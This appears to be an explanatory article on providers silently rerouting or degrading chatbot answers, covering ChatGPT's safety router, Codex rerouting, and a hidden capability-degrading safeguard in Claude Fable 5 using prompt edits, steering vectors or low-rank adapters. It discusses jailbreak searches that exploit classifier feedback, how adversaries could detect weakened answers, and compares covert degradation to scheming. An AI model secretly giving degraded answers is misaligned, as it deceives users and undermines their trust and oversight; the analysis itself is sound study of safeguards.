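A substituted answer gives the user no reason to check it. A user who is suspicious anyway can't find out whether the answer is false by asking again, because the second answer may be as false as the first. The user would have to know enough about the subject to find the error, and people often ask a chatbot because they lack that knowledge.

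## What happens when a request is passed to a different model?

A provider can also send a request to a different model without editing the prompt or the answer. The user still gets a complete reply with no error message, so a switch can be harder to notice than a filter.

### How one conversation can mix models

A language model keeps no memory of its own between messages, so the app sends it the conversation so far with each new user message. Any model can continue a transcript that another model began, so a router can choose a model for each message. A classifier checks the new message and its context, and the router then sends the transcript to either the model the user selected or a substitute.

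Suppose a man selects GPT-4o in ChatGPT and asks for a soup recipe, then mentions that his late father used to make it, and then asks how long to boil the beans. The router might send only the second message to another model. GPT-4o would then answer the third with the other model's reply in the transcript, which may affect the tone of its later replies.

Even a low rate of switching can touch many long conversations. If a router flags each message with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one switch in $n$ messages is

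$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1% and a conversation of 50 messages, the chance that the conversation is mixed is about 40%. Real flags probably cluster, because an upsetting subject tends to last for several messages. Fewer conversations would then be mixed, but each mixed one would contain more switches.

ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a quick chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Turley compared the safety router to this one. The comparison is fair technically, but users who select GPT-4o, unlike those who use an automatic mode, have not asked the system to choose a model for them.

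### ChatGPT's safety router

Many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o in particular. In spring 2025, an update made the model so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, and OpenAI withdrew the update. When GPT-5 came out later that year, people who missed GPT-4o complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI made it warmer. The Decoder traces both problems to OpenAI's decision to make ChatGPT act like an empathetic conversation partner.

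The Decoder reported in *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism* that OpenAI was also facing criticism over how ChatGPT handled mental health emergencies. In its routing plan of September 2, 2025, OpenAI cited signs of "acute distress" as an example of a sensitive conversation and said the switch would apply whichever model the person had selected. The company's tests had shown that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

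On September 27, a post on X reported that ChatGPT was switching models without telling users. A day later, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. The replies' metadata showed that an "autoswitcher" was active and that some replies came from `gpt-5-chat-safety`, a model OpenAI had not documented. Lex had selected GPT-5's automatic mode, so the router wasn't confined to GPT-4o.

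Lex's most useful evidence is a pair of nearly identical requests. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which used Lex's name for the chatbot, went to the safety model. Neither request contains any sign of distress. But they came at different points in a conversation, and the second added praise and a name, so the pair can't show which of these differences mattered. The 48 exchanges also came from one person who often addressed the chatbot as a character. They show that harmless messages could trigger the router, but not how often this happened to anyone else.

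Lex's accusation that OpenAI contradicted its own announcement goes too far, since the September 2 post gave acute distress only as an example of a sensitive conversation. But few readers of that post would have guessed that a compliment could count as one.

Turley responded on September 28 that OpenAI had seen "the strong reactions to 4o responses" and was testing a system that might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Each switch was temporary, and users could ask which model was active.

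Asking was an awkward remedy. The question is itself a new message, so the router chooses a model for it too. A user who got a strange reply and then asked which model was active might be back with GPT-4o by then. The reverse could also happen, because questions about the chatbot's own persona were among the things that users found could trigger a switch. (Whether a model's statements about its own identity are reliable is a separate problem.)

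Paying subscribers were especially angry. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, quotes one who called the model selection menu "basically UI theater". Users could not turn the router off, which Nield compares to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a house with no children. The Decoder reports that users also identified a second substitute, `gpt-5-a-t-mini`, which seemed to answer prompts that might be asking for something illegal, although Turley's statement had mentioned only sensitive and emotional topics.

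### Did the substitute give better answers?

OpenAI had a serious reason to intervene. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Per million weekly users, that would be roughly 1,500, 700 and 1,500 people, with some overlap.

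The same post has the best evidence that a switch away from GPT-4o could help. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and compared a new version of GPT-5 with earlier models. The new version gave fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in all three areas:

- 39% fewer on psychosis, mania and similar problems
- 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide
- 42% fewer on emotional reliance

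The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable, but these are large differences.

However, the model in this comparison probably wasn't the one people encountered in September. OpenAI labels a version in the post `gpt-5-oct-3`, which suggests it arrived in early October. The previous GPT-5 did much worse on OpenAI's automated tests, which use deliberately hard conversations. It met OpenAI's standards in 27% of the mental health cases, compared with 92% for the new version, and in 50% of the emotional reliance cases, compared with 97%. OpenAI gives no separate scores for `gpt-5-chat-safety`. So there is a good case for moving a GPT-4o user in crisis to GPT-5 from October on, but the case is much less certain for the weeks when users discovered the router.

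We can also learn little from the clinicians' results about harmless messages, which probably triggered most of the switches. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It estimates that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so, as with rare harmful requests, even a good detector would probably flag more messages wrongly than correctly. OpenAI could reasonably accept many mistakes, because missing a suicidal message may lead to a death, while a harmless message flagged by mistake still gets an answer.

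Attached users may also dislike the replies that clinicians prefer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they prefer talking to AIs over real people. In the recommended reply, ChatGPT thanks them and says it is there to complement the people in their life and cannot replace them. That seems like a good answer, but a person who came to GPT-4o for companionship could easily feel rejected by it.

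After the complaints, OpenAI built more of the safety behavior into the default model, so that its users could get a more careful answer without a switch. The October post confirms that the company still rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to "safer models", but doesn't mention a notice at the moment of a switch or a way to decline one. Later, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that it keeps for a limited time. ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation when there is a serious safety concern. Like the reminders that Anthropic inserts into chats, these summaries change the model's input without requiring a different model.

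### The rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI used a similar router for programmers a few months later. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, which can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. This was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its scale for dangerous abilities. A model at that level might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, while OpenAI held back full API access and reserved riskier security work for vetted professionals.

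If a classifier detected suspicious activity, the router sent the traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills. OpenAI warned at launch that its monitors might affect developers doing security work, but it didn't say in that warning that another model might answer. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* later described the switch.

In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a paying customer describes working with GPT-5.3-Codex from the morning of February 12 and noticing in the afternoon that it had become much slower and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logging and saw that the response listed the model as `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. The server had reported the switch accurately, but Codex hadn't shown it on the screen. Users who read the raw data could see that a particular request had been switched, but for everyone else the switch was covert.

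OpenAI planned to add notices to every version of Codex, according to a passage quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The first change soon followed in *add(core): safety check downgrade warning* (Matin, 2026), dated February 16, which made Codex compare the requested model with the one the server named. If they differed, Codex displayed a warning for that turn, explained the switch to GPT-5.2 and pointed the user to an identity check. The warning could also appear if the model changed partway through an answer.

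A day later, *Feat: add model reroute notification* created a separate message for other software built on Codex, containing the requested model, the model that answered and a reason for the switch. At first the only reason was `high_risk_cyber_activity`, but the change was meant to allow for others, such as a shortage of computing capacity. A developer could then use the reason to tell a safety switch from an ordinary one, which would not be possible from the model's name alone.

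The rollout to other versions is harder to date. The *Codex Manual* promised notices in all of them "in the next few days", and that wording remained after OpenAI added GPT-5.5, a later model, to the manual.

OpenAI expected the safeguard to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and gave no percentage in the manual. A share of traffic would understate the effect on individuals, because the early checks often applied to whole accounts. One developer might have every request rerouted while thousands of others noticed nothing. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

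The classifier certainly produced false positives, but there is no good count of them. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects reports of them from Codex's public issue tracker. One programmer was reorganizing a user interface, another was preparing a machine learning model for a competition, and a third was working on a video downloader that used their own browser cookies. OpenAI staff thanked one of them for helping to tune the classifier. People who weren't flagged had no reason to write, so these reports can't give an error rate.

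Vaughan adds that GPT-5.2 was more likely to refuse anything related to security. A flagged programmer could therefore be moved to the weaker model and then refused.

### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI's later cybersecurity safeguards rely more on delays and blocks. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI showed users a message saying that the chat had been "flagged for possible cybersecurity risk" and suggesting that they rephrase the request or apply for authorized access.

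For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a check that could delay an answer. Codex displayed a notice and sometimes offered to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI told users that accepting was optional and that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", a promise that covers only the retry button. After several requests that looked risky, the extra checks could apply to everything a person asked the larger GPT-5.6 models, including questions unrelated to security or biology.

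By July 2026, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* covered ChatGPT, Codex and the API. It says an answer may arrive late or not at all, and doesn't mention a substitute model. For the specialist model GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an API error with the code `cyber_policy`, which a developer can search for in a log. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can suspend access for the whole organization, or only for one end user if the developer has given each user an identifier.

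The API page also says that Codex has different safeguards, so it doesn't establish that rerouting has ended in Codex. These pages don't cover emotional conversations in ChatGPT either. OpenAI's documented notices are now fairly clear for security and biology, the areas where developers complained, but its posts on emotional conversations still don't describe any notice when the model switches.

### A familiar voice and a missing skill

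A stronger model doesn't necessarily make up for what a GPT-4o user loses in the switch. The man who mentioned his father may have wanted the voice he had been talking to all week, with its jokes and its way of addressing him. If the tone changes just after he says something personal, he may think he said something wrong. A notice would correct that impression but wouldn't restore the voice, and a badly worded one could make him feel that the company had marked him as a psychiatric case. A notice saying only that another model had answered, as Anthropic's visible fallback does, would make that less likely.

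A programmer probably cares more about whether the code works than about tone. The weaker model's mistakes can outlast the conversation because its code stays in the project. Someone who believes that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote the code may blame their own instructions for a mistake, or conclude that the new model is no better than the old one. Vaughan points out that a company may also have to record which model did the work. Telling these users promptly about the switch solves much of the problem, since they can then wait, use another tool or check the affected files again.

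OpenAI also let programmers ask for the stronger model back by verifying their identity through its Trusted Access program. This annoyed some customers, one of whom complains in *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* about having to provide government identification and a video selfie on top of paying $2,400 a year. The customer who found GPT-5.2 in the log had completed the check but reported that the rerouting came back.

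## What was the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5?

With the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, the model would still write the answer itself, but the answer would be less useful. Anthropic designed the safeguard to leave no trace, unlike OpenAI's rerouting of programmers' requests, where the server's response named the model that had answered.

### The original system card

Anthropic described the safeguard in three paragraphs of a 319-page system card, on page 13 according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic replaced those paragraphs two days later. The PDF is still dated June 9, 2026 on its cover but now describes a different design, so readers have to rely on other people's copies for the original wording. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reproduces all three paragraphs. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert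 quoted most of the passage on launch day in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, and the wording matches.

Anthropic began by explaining that it was concerned about speeding up AI development as a whole, and especially about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards. It said it was uncertain how severe these risks were.

The restriction applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines, which feed a model enormous amounts of text in the first stage of its training; distributed training infrastructure, which spreads that work over many chips; and the design of machine learning accelerators, which are the chips themselves. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing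 models, but Anthropic argued that a technical limit would slow down companies willing to break that ban.

In the third paragraph, Anthropic said the part that caused the trouble, which was that users would see notices about Fable 5's other new safeguards but not about this one, and that no other model would take over. Anthropic expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from weaker help with frontier models, and added that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". It is hard to see how both could be fully true for someone building a frontier model.

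Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If "traffic" means requests, 0.03% is 300 in every million. But the effect on one organization could have been much larger. Suppose all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organizations, and that these organizations sent an average number of requests. Anthropic would then have weakened its answers to

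$$\frac{0.03\%}{0.1\%} = 30\%$$

of their requests. AI developers probably send far more requests than the average customer, which would lower the share. At ten times the average, it would be 3%. Both of Anthropic's figures were forecasts that customers had no way to check.

### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as methods. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 why a training run on 2,000 chips spends half its time moving data between them. If a detector flags the question, the provider applies one of these methods to that request only.

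Prompt modification works like the rewriting of image prompts. The provider could remove the measurements the engineer pasted in, or add an instruction to keep the advice general. The engineer might then get a sensible checklist about network speed that doesn't identify the fault. But an added instruction is text, so a clever user may get the model to repeat it, as one user did with Gemini.

A steering vector acts inside the model. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To make a steering vector, a researcher can run the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as novice and expert answers to questions about training. The researcher averages the activations at one layer for each set and subtracts one average from the other:

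$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{novice}} - \bar{h}_{\text{expert}}$$

When the model answers a flagged request, the provider adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at that layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. At zero, nothing changes. A small value might make the engineer's answer shallower, while a very large one tends to produce nonsense. Steering doesn't change the engineer's question or the model's trained weights. Panfilov and colleagues found with their math problems that it can have a big effect on accuracy.

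Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples. In parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the provider trains only a small number of weights, often new ones, and leaves the rest alone. The best-known version, low-rank adaptation, changes a table of weights $W$ by adding the product of two much narrower tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 8,192 by 8,192, it contains about 67 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they contain only 262,144, or about 0.4% as many. A provider can keep such a small addition in memory beside the main model and use it only for flagged requests. The addition's effect depends on the examples used to train it, so mediocre answers about training infrastructure, mixed with good answers about everything else, could make the model worse at that subject alone.

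Under all three methods, the response could still name Fable 5 as the model that answered. That label would be clearly accurate if the prompt had been edited, but more debatable if the model used extra weights trained to make it worse.

Anthropic introduced its list with "such as", so we can't tell which of the listed methods it used at launch, whether it combined them, or whether it used others. Two days later, Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) described the original safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". That phrase fits steering or extra weights a little better than an edited prompt, but it doesn't rule out any method.

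Anthropic also didn't say how much worse the answers would be. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* mentions a subtle bug in the user's code as one possible result, but gives no evidence that Fable 5 ever inserted one. Anthropic's promise of helpful responses suggests something milder. The difference would matter to the engineer because vague advice might waste an afternoon, while a wrong fix could waste a whole training run.

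### What the launch post left out

Customers who read only the launch post would not have learned about the hidden safeguard. In the post, Anthropic said its new classifiers covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Claude Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests in these areas, and users would "be informed whenever this occurs". This was accurate for those three areas, but the post did not mention the fourth area, which the hidden safeguard covered.

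The post also reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the version of the same model for vetted partners. A session with silently weakened answers would have counted as one without fallback, because no other model took over. At the rates Anthropic expected, such sessions would barely have changed the average performance. But an AI developer who saw no fallback notice could easily have taken this claim as a promise of full performance.

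Early coverage repeated the omission. The Decoder reported that the classifiers covered three areas. Once the hidden safeguard became news, some reports confused it with the one for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. WinBuzzer (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic had apologized for "invisible" safeguards against distillation, but those had been visible from the start. A company distilling Fable 5 might ask it 100,000 questions on every subject and save the replies, while the engineer with the slow training run wants help with one problem and has no plan to copy the model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, distinguished the two safeguards.

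Other outlets misdescribed how the safeguard worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable 5 would "default to a less capable model". Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also described quiet rerouting, and said Anthropic's documentation didn't disclose the restriction. Anthropic did disclose the restriction in the system card, which ruled out switching models. A developer who believed these reports might have searched old logs for another model's name, found none, and wrongly concluded that the safeguard had never affected them.

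### From discovery to apology

The earliest record suggests that people learned of the safeguard by reading the system card, although Engadget's account suggests that researchers caught Fable 5 behaving oddly. In the Hacker News thread *System Card*, a commenter quoted the passage about the safeguard 52 minutes after someone posted the document there. The next day, Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credited Jonathon Ready with highlighting the passage. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

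The criticism started within hours of the launch. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) found that it came from both open-source researchers who already disliked Anthropic's closed approach and safety experts who usually agree with the company.

Many of them objected mainly to the secrecy. Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". In the Interconnects article, Lambert accepted the restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, which users could see, and asked why Anthropic hadn't built the same kind of classifier for AI research. Lambert thought this difference in treatment looked like a way to protect Anthropic's lead, and also called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI".

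Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that degrading machine learning research without telling the user was "shockingly hostile". He argued in another post that the policy would make people more willing to believe that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. According to robotwave's *AI Waves 13*, the research platform alphaXiv complained that if an experiment fails after a silently weakened answer, the researcher can't tell whether to blame the idea, the code or the provider.

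Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried, a problem that notifying users would not have solved. He argued that the frontier would therefore keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. He proposed instead that the leading lab stop using its top model for frontier AI work and let everyone else have it. This would remove the leader's advantage, but it would also give the model to the careless developers that Anthropic said it was worried about.

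Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, imagined a cancer or Alzheimer's researcher whose model became "a bit dumb" whenever the work involved AI. Anthropic's examples were much narrower, and few medical researchers design chips or build pretraining pipelines. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that there is no clear border between frontier development and other AI research, and that the detector would also make mistakes. The author had spoken with many friends in AI safety research, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard. As a result, they were very reluctant to use Fable 5, an effect that the 0.03% estimate leaves out.

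The same post compares the safeguard to scheming, in which an AI system appears helpful while secretly working toward some other goal. An important difference is that here a company chose the goal and published the policy. The comparison is still uncomfortable for Anthropic, because its system card assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers, and the company had deliberately arranged a limited version of this with the hidden safeguard. The changelog of the revised card shows that this part of the risk assessment originally had a footnote about the alignment of models running the safeguard, which Anthropic removed as no longer relevant.

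Anthropic gave in late on Wednesday, June 10, according to Understanding AI. The company told Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. In a longer statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard to launch quickly with very few false positives. Starting that week, Opus 4.8 would visibly take over flagged requests, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic updated the system card on June 11.

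The restriction itself stayed, and Anthropic now gave another reason for it. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, and that the safeguards kept adversaries from using Claude to catch up. The original passage had given chip design as an example but hadn't mentioned national security.

The change therefore addressed alphaXiv's problem but not Howard's. Willison was pleased that the secrecy had ended but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Lambert praised the quick response but felt it didn't fully restore trust.

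The hidden version was in service for at most three days. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 on June 12 after a US export-control directive. Outsiders therefore had little time to measure what the safeguard did, and they could no longer test the original design when the model returned in July.

### Apparent distress in early versions

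Anthropic kept one part of the original account in the revised system card. Section 7.6 is about "model welfare", the possibility that an AI model has interests or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic doesn't claim to know whether Claude has any, but it looks for signs of distress and asks its models about their preferences.

Early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, and Anthropic observed "apparent distress" as a result. It compared the behavior to "answer thrashing", in which a model keeps producing an answer other than the one it was trying to give. Anthropic had listed answer thrashing as a welfare-relevant observation in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model.

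This is also one of the few clues to how the prototypes worked. They seem to have disrupted the model's thinking, whereas Anthropic presumably wanted a smooth but less expert answer. A modification may have pushed the model toward a worse answer while the rest of the model could still detect the mistake, so it kept trying to correct itself. Anthropic had a practical reason to fix this as well as a moral one, since a model that visibly struggles with one subject could reveal a covert safeguard.

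During development, Anthropic checked for distress using outward signs and internal probes. It reports that the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version of the safeguard than without it. Section 7.6 gives no scores for this comparison, so readers can't judge how small an increase the tests could have detected.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the result. In *Fable and Mythos*, he finds it "very obvious" that such modifications would distress Claude, and suspects that Anthropic's tests missed the distress. He has no measurements of his own, but he points out that in other tests the probes registered more joy and less fear when an interviewer began by introducing themselves as a member of Anthropic's model welfare team. A reading of "no increase" may therefore depend on the situation in which Anthropic took it.

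Anthropic also wanted to know whether using the safeguard would go against the model's preferences. It gave Claude models internal documents about the design and interviewed them, both by hand and with automated questions. Mythos 5 raised several concerns. Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch, but the section doesn't list any of the concerns. Mowshowitz, reviewing the card's other interviews, notes that Mythos 5 asked Anthropic to apply its welfare process to modifications made while the model runs, and expressed concern about steering for purposes other than safety and research.

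When Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback, Mythos 5 preferred the new design but still had some concerns. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports a similar view from Fable 5, which described silent degradation as "considerably more uncomfortable than refusal" because a refusal at least lets people know where they stand. But Fable 5 called a narrow, publicly disclosed version of the policy "defensible".

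These answers are weak evidence about what the model wants, if it wants anything. Fable 5 had searched the web and found articles about the controversy before it replied, and the author suspects that they influenced its reply. In Anthropic's interviews, the model knew that its developer was asking. Mythos 5 repeatedly urged Anthropic not to take its self-reports at face value and to check them against evidence of its internal states.

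## Does hiding a safeguard make it more effective?

Anthropic apologized for hiding the safeguard in Fable 5 but maintained that hiding it had a technical advantage. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," it wrote in the statement Willison quotes, and making them robust takes time. Anthropic believed it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, so it expected few false positives.

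### The case for hiding

A visible block shows someone testing a safeguard's limits which attempts failed. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* explains that many automated searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, rely on this feedback. The UK government's AI Security Institute published a method that found jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers using only whether each attempt was flagged. If a safeguard silently weakens the answer instead, the search program gets a reply every time and has to work out whether that reply is worse than it should be.

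Secrecy may also let the provider flag fewer harmless requests. Suppose a classifier gives every request a risk score from 0 to 100, and harmful requests usually score above 80. If blocks are visible, an adversary can keep rewording a harmful request until it scores below the threshold for flagging. The provider might then have to lower the threshold to 60, which would also flag many harmless requests that score between 60 and 80. If the adversary can't tell where the threshold is, the provider can leave it close to 80.

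Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, makes the same argument and considers it Anthropic's real reason. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned customers to expect more false positives while it improved the classifiers. In its revised system card, Anthropic wrote that it had put robustness and coverage first and would work on precision after launch. So the argument for hiding a safeguard is that it helps stop adversaries and also leaves most harmless users better off, because it interferes with fewer of them.

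### Can an adversary recognize a weakened answer?

Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* disagreed about whether hiding the safeguards makes them more effective. One thought that China would need only a few hours to learn what weakened answers looked like and would then treat them as refusals. Another doubted it, because someone who has never seen Fable 5's best work on AI research has nothing to compare the weakened version with. The first replied that an adversary could build a basis for comparison from enough answers.

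A further reply pointed out that a model's best work may appear only some of the time. Suppose Fable 5 at full strength has a brilliant idea in a fraction $p$ of its answers to a hard problem, and the weakened version never does. The chance that the full-strength model gives $n$ ordinary answers in a row is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 20%, this chance falls below 5% only after 14 answers. If $p$ is 5%, it takes 59 answers. A visible block gives the same information after one request. Hiding the safeguard would therefore greatly slow an automated search, which may have to try thousands of wordings. It would also force the adversary to send a larger number of suspicious requests, which the provider might notice. The first commenter objected that honest customers would also rerun hard questions and keep the best answer, so the extra requests might not stand out.

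Whether hiding a safeguard makes it more effective depends largely on how easily the adversary can check the model's answers. Someone who asks for a working program can run it, and an engineer who asks how to speed up a training run can time the result, but advice about which experiment to try next may take weeks to test. Panfilov and colleagues found that faked answers misled automated judges, which supports the case for hiding, but those judges could only read the answers. An adversary who can test them would be harder to fool.

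After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, one commenter described Fable 5 handing over to Opus 4.8 while they were checking possibly faulty math in a machine learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was so good that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without the notice. They weren't looking for a weaker answer, so the case tells us little about a determined adversary. But it does suggest a problem for hidden safeguards, because a safeguard withholds very little if the weaker answer is nearly as good. A small loss of quality could still slow down a large project over thousands of answers, but that many answers would also give the project's members more chances to detect the loss.

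### What the system card gave away

Anthropic's policy-level disclosure weakened the safeguard without making it useless. A rival lab that read the system card knew which subject the safeguard covered and which methods Anthropic might use, and could no longer assume that an answer without a notice was Fable 5's best. But it still didn't know which requests triggered the safeguard, and that is the secret that matters for probing.

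The disclosure may have deterred some rivals from using Fable 5 for frontier work, but it also put off AI safety researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic overlooked this when it tried to affect as few people as possible. He compares the hidden safeguard, which affects 0.03% of queries, with a visible one that triggers ten times as often. If users worry about hidden weakening in 3% of their queries, they worry about a hundred times as many queries as the hidden safeguard affects. His 3% figure is hypothetical, but the point holds as long as users worry about far more queries than the safeguard affects.

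Anthropic could have avoided the worry, at least for a while, by disclosing nothing. Several people in the comments wondered why it hadn't. One suggested that secrecy would have alienated some of Anthropic's researchers, and that a leak would have hurt its reputation far more than an admission. Disclosing the policy warns adversaries and worries harmless users, but keeping it secret makes the safeguard depend on the silence of every employee who knows about it.

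### Why biology and cybersecurity had visible safeguards

If hiding a safeguard makes it more effective, it seems odd that Anthropic didn't hide its safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks, where the potential harm was more immediate. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raises this point in a footnote but doesn't resolve it.

Anthropic hasn't directly explained the difference either, but timing probably accounts for much of it. The company had run classifiers on earlier models for some time and tested the new cybersecurity ones heavily. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a program that pays people to find flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide range of requests). The UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test, but Anthropic still had some evidence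 that these classifiers could withstand probing. Its June 11 statement suggests that it had no equally robust classifier for frontier AI development and didn't want to delay the launch to build one.

The safeguard's breadth is another likely reason for making the fallback visible. Fable 5 initially fell back to Opus 4.8 on most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic could hardly have weakened all those answers in secret while promising that the safeguard would affect almost nobody. Hidden errors could also have been dangerous. A developer who asks whether a program has security flaws and gets a deliberately shallow review may conclude that the program is safe and release it. If the fallback is visible, the developer at least knows to get a second opinion.

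Developers can also hinder probing without hiding a safeguard. Anthropic's stated goal at launch was to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. It began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It now also bills refusals in biology, distillation and frontier AI development, even when the block comes before any output. The purpose, according to its help page on model switching, is "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 blocked requests of 2,000 tokens each would cost $200. That might discourage a hobbyist but not a well-funded lab, so the fee probably matters less than the monitoring.

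A provider can also hide that it has noticed something without making the answer worse. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity prompts into those it allows, monitors or blocks. Monitoring gives an adversary no signal to learn from, and harmless users still get a full answer. Because harmful users get one too, monitoring suits cases where one answer does little damage and the provider can act later.

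According to the same help page, by September 2026 frontier AI development was among the three areas where Anthropic's classifiers had their lowest false positive rates. The safeguard had been visible for most of the time since June, so this weakens the claim that a visible safeguard has to be imprecise, at least once developers have had a few months to work on it. But the page gives no rates, so we can't tell whether the visible version ever became as precise as Anthropic expected the hidden one to be.

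### How hiding hurts the safeguard

A hidden safeguard is harder to correct because users can't report flags they don't see. When Anthropic made this safeguard visible, it asked people to report mistaken flags through a command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its apps or an appeal form for API requests.

Understanding AI reports that the day after the launch, a visible safeguard made Fable 5 switch to Opus 4.8 in response to the question "What is protein?" By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. The article doesn't establish that a complaint led to the change. But if Anthropic had hidden the safeguard, the writer would have received a slightly worse explanation of protein and probably would have had nothing to report.

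Outsiders can also measure a visible safeguard. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by Vals AI, a company that compares models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%. Because the refusals were visible, Vals AI knew that the safeguards had caused the drop. If the safeguards had secretly weakened the answers instead, Vals AI might have concluded that the model was bad at science. Another outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, counted how often the classifier blocked harmless academic questions, which was possible only because the blocks were visible.

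A provider that hides a safeguard can still find some of its errors. Anthropic planned to use its 30 days of stored traffic to find false positives as well as attacks, and its staff could have reviewed a sample of the hidden flags. But reviewers often can't tell from stored text why someone asked a question. A student reproducing an old training method and an engineer at a rival lab may write the same prompt, and if the student is wrongly flagged, they can clear up the mistake only by learning about the flag and complaining. The provider also has less reason to spend money on fixing errors that never cause complaints.

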